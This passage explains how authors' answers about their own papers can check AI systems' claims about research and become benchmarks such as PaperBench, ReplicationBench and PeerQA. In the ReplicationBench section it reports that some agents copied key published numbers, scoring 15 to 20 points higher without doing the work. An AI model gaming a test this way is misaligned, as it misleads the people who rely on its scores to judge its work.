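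An audit measures errors but corrects only those in its sample. Stored answers can correct more, because they can be reused when an AI service repeats a statement. Suppose that each of the 50,000 most-cited authors in the earlier example has one popular paper, and that ten different statements cover nearly everything the service says about it. That makes 500,000 questions, which the authors would tolerate over two years. If they answer a quarter of them, and the service repeats all ten statements about equally often, the stored answers apply to an eighth of all its claims. Asking about each claim separately would cover 0.6 percent. The concentration of claims on popular papers, which made individual queries so inefficient, makes stored answers more useful.

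Matching is the weak point, because software has to recognise when two sentences make the same claim, and a small change of wording can matter. For example, a dulaglutide trial author might confirm that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg beat placebo over 26 weeks. That answer covers a paraphrase, but not a sentence that leaves out the 26 weeks or adds that the drug is safe.

Developers can also turn authors' answers into tests for AI systems. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers without access to the authors' code. For each paper, OpenAI's engineers drafted a list of requirements, such as a correctly implemented step or a result that matches the original, and one of the paper's authors corrected it. The authors also clarified points that the papers left vague. The 20 lists contain 8,316 items that a grader can mark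 as passed or failed, and an agent's score is the weighted share of items it passes.

Of the 42 authors the team approached, 20 (48 percent) agreed to take part. The work took many tens of hours per paper, shared between engineers and the author. That rate of agreement is surprisingly high, but the team had first filtered out papers whose authors seemed unlikely to cooperate. Nobody has to ask the authors again, because a language model does the grading. Its verdicts matched those of human experts fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.83 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

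The best agent scored 21.0 percent in April 2025. People with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4 percent on three of the papers after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each. A year later, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 29.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 33.7 percent for the team's own system, which runs several agents on the model GLM-5. The team used a newer grader, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the 2025 ones. They put the cost of a full evaluation at about $832, and it took none of the source authors' time.

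Source authors had a larger part in *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They wrote most of its 111 tasks, which cover 20 astrophysics papers. One task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the expected answer is 864,268. Authors also set how far a number may deviate and still be correct, which only someone who knows the method can do well. A computer can then grade any number of attempts.

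The best model in that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22 percent in 2025, and no later result seems to be available. Ye and colleagues also checked whether models remembered the published results. When they took away the tools for running code and asked for guesses, the models got fewer than 9 percent right. The team had removed the key numbers from the papers because some agents copied them when they were left in, scoring at least 15 to 20 points higher without doing the work.

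Experts other than a paper's authors can also build such tests. For *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), specialists turned 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics into tasks, spending about ten hours on each, and two other experts reviewed every task. GPT-6 Astra earned 59 percent of the available credit on average but fully reproduced only 14 percent of the papers. Nobody appears to have built the same task with and without an author, so it is unclear how much author involvement improved the PaperBench tasks.

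### Questions and labels

PeerQA comes closer to a consultation than replicating an experiment does, because researchers answered questions about what their own papers say. The questions came from peer reviews. A language model rewrote them so that they made sense on their own, and a person removed unsuitable ones. Authors then highlighted the sentences that answered a question and wrote a short answer, or marked the question as unanswerable from the paper. They marked 112 of the 579 questions as unanswerable. For five of the 208 papers, the team couldn't reach an author, so one of its own professors answered instead.

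The unanswerable questions are especially useful because they test whether an AI system indicates that a paper doesn't cover something. Joanne McKenzie's review, for instance, did not cover psychotherapy. In the original tests, some models answered too readily, while the others, including GPT-4o, too often responded that the paper had no answer.

The highlighted passages test how well software links a claim to its source. In early 2025, the best search method placed 69 percent of the relevant paragraphs among its top ten results. Newer systems probably do better. *ScholarStack* (2026) still uses PeerQA to compare ways of giving papers to AI agents, more than a year and a half after the authors answered.

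Some of the authors' written answers included facts that were not in the paper, so a model that reported the paper faithfully could lose points for omitting them. To avoid this, Baumgärtner and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the highlighted passages. Automatic scoring also gave low scores to some correct answers. Of the 80 lowest-scoring answers by GPT-3.5, 35 were correct, and they often scored low because they were worded differently.

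Authors' answers can also go into training data. EMBO's SourceData collection covers 18,689 figures from 3,223 articles, and its curators ask authors only about doubtful cases. Abreu-Vicente and colleagues trained small language models on the collection to find and classify genes, cells, chemicals and other items in new figure captions. The best model reached an overall F1 score of 0.85. It scored 0.93 for genes and proteins but 0.70 for diseases, which had far fewer examples.

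The models did worse on names that had not appeared in training. An author who explains which protein a figure shows therefore helps a model most with that protein, and less with proteins that were not in its training data. The team does not report how the models would have done without the authors' answers, so the answers' contribution to these scores is unknown. Developers should keep some authors' answers out of the training data, because an answer can no longer be used to test a model fairly once the model has been trained on it.

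### New claims

If an AI system reports 95 percent of test claims correctly, about one in 20 similar claims will be wrong, but the score is an average and can't identify which. A reader can use it to choose between two systems, but not to decide whether to rely on a particular drug dose that one of them reports.

New claims may also be harder than the ones in the test. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gave several agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, papers from different years to replicate, and every agent did worse on more recent ones. This may be partly because the models had seen more code and discussion about the older papers. Whatever the cause, a test built from 2024 papers will probably overstate how well a system reports on a paper from last week.

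Old scores can also understate what current agents can do. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its published code. On its hardest tasks, the best score rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The test's maintainers then declared it solved.

A test can be kept fresh by using what authors publish anyway. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) presents a test that compares AI-written conclusions with those of recent Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical trials. The September 2026 round used 185 reviews published since July 2025. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an F1 score of 0.41, up from 0.34 for the best model when the test began. The reviews' authors didn't have to answer any emails, but they also didn't judge the AI system's sentences, so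 a conclusion that differs from theirs for a good reason would lose points.

Stored answers can also go out of date. An author may confirm a sentence in March and correct the paper in June, so a database of answers has to record the version of the paper and track corrections and retractions. A newly published paper has no stored answers, and a high score on older papers can't replace them, so someone still has to read the new paper or ask its author.
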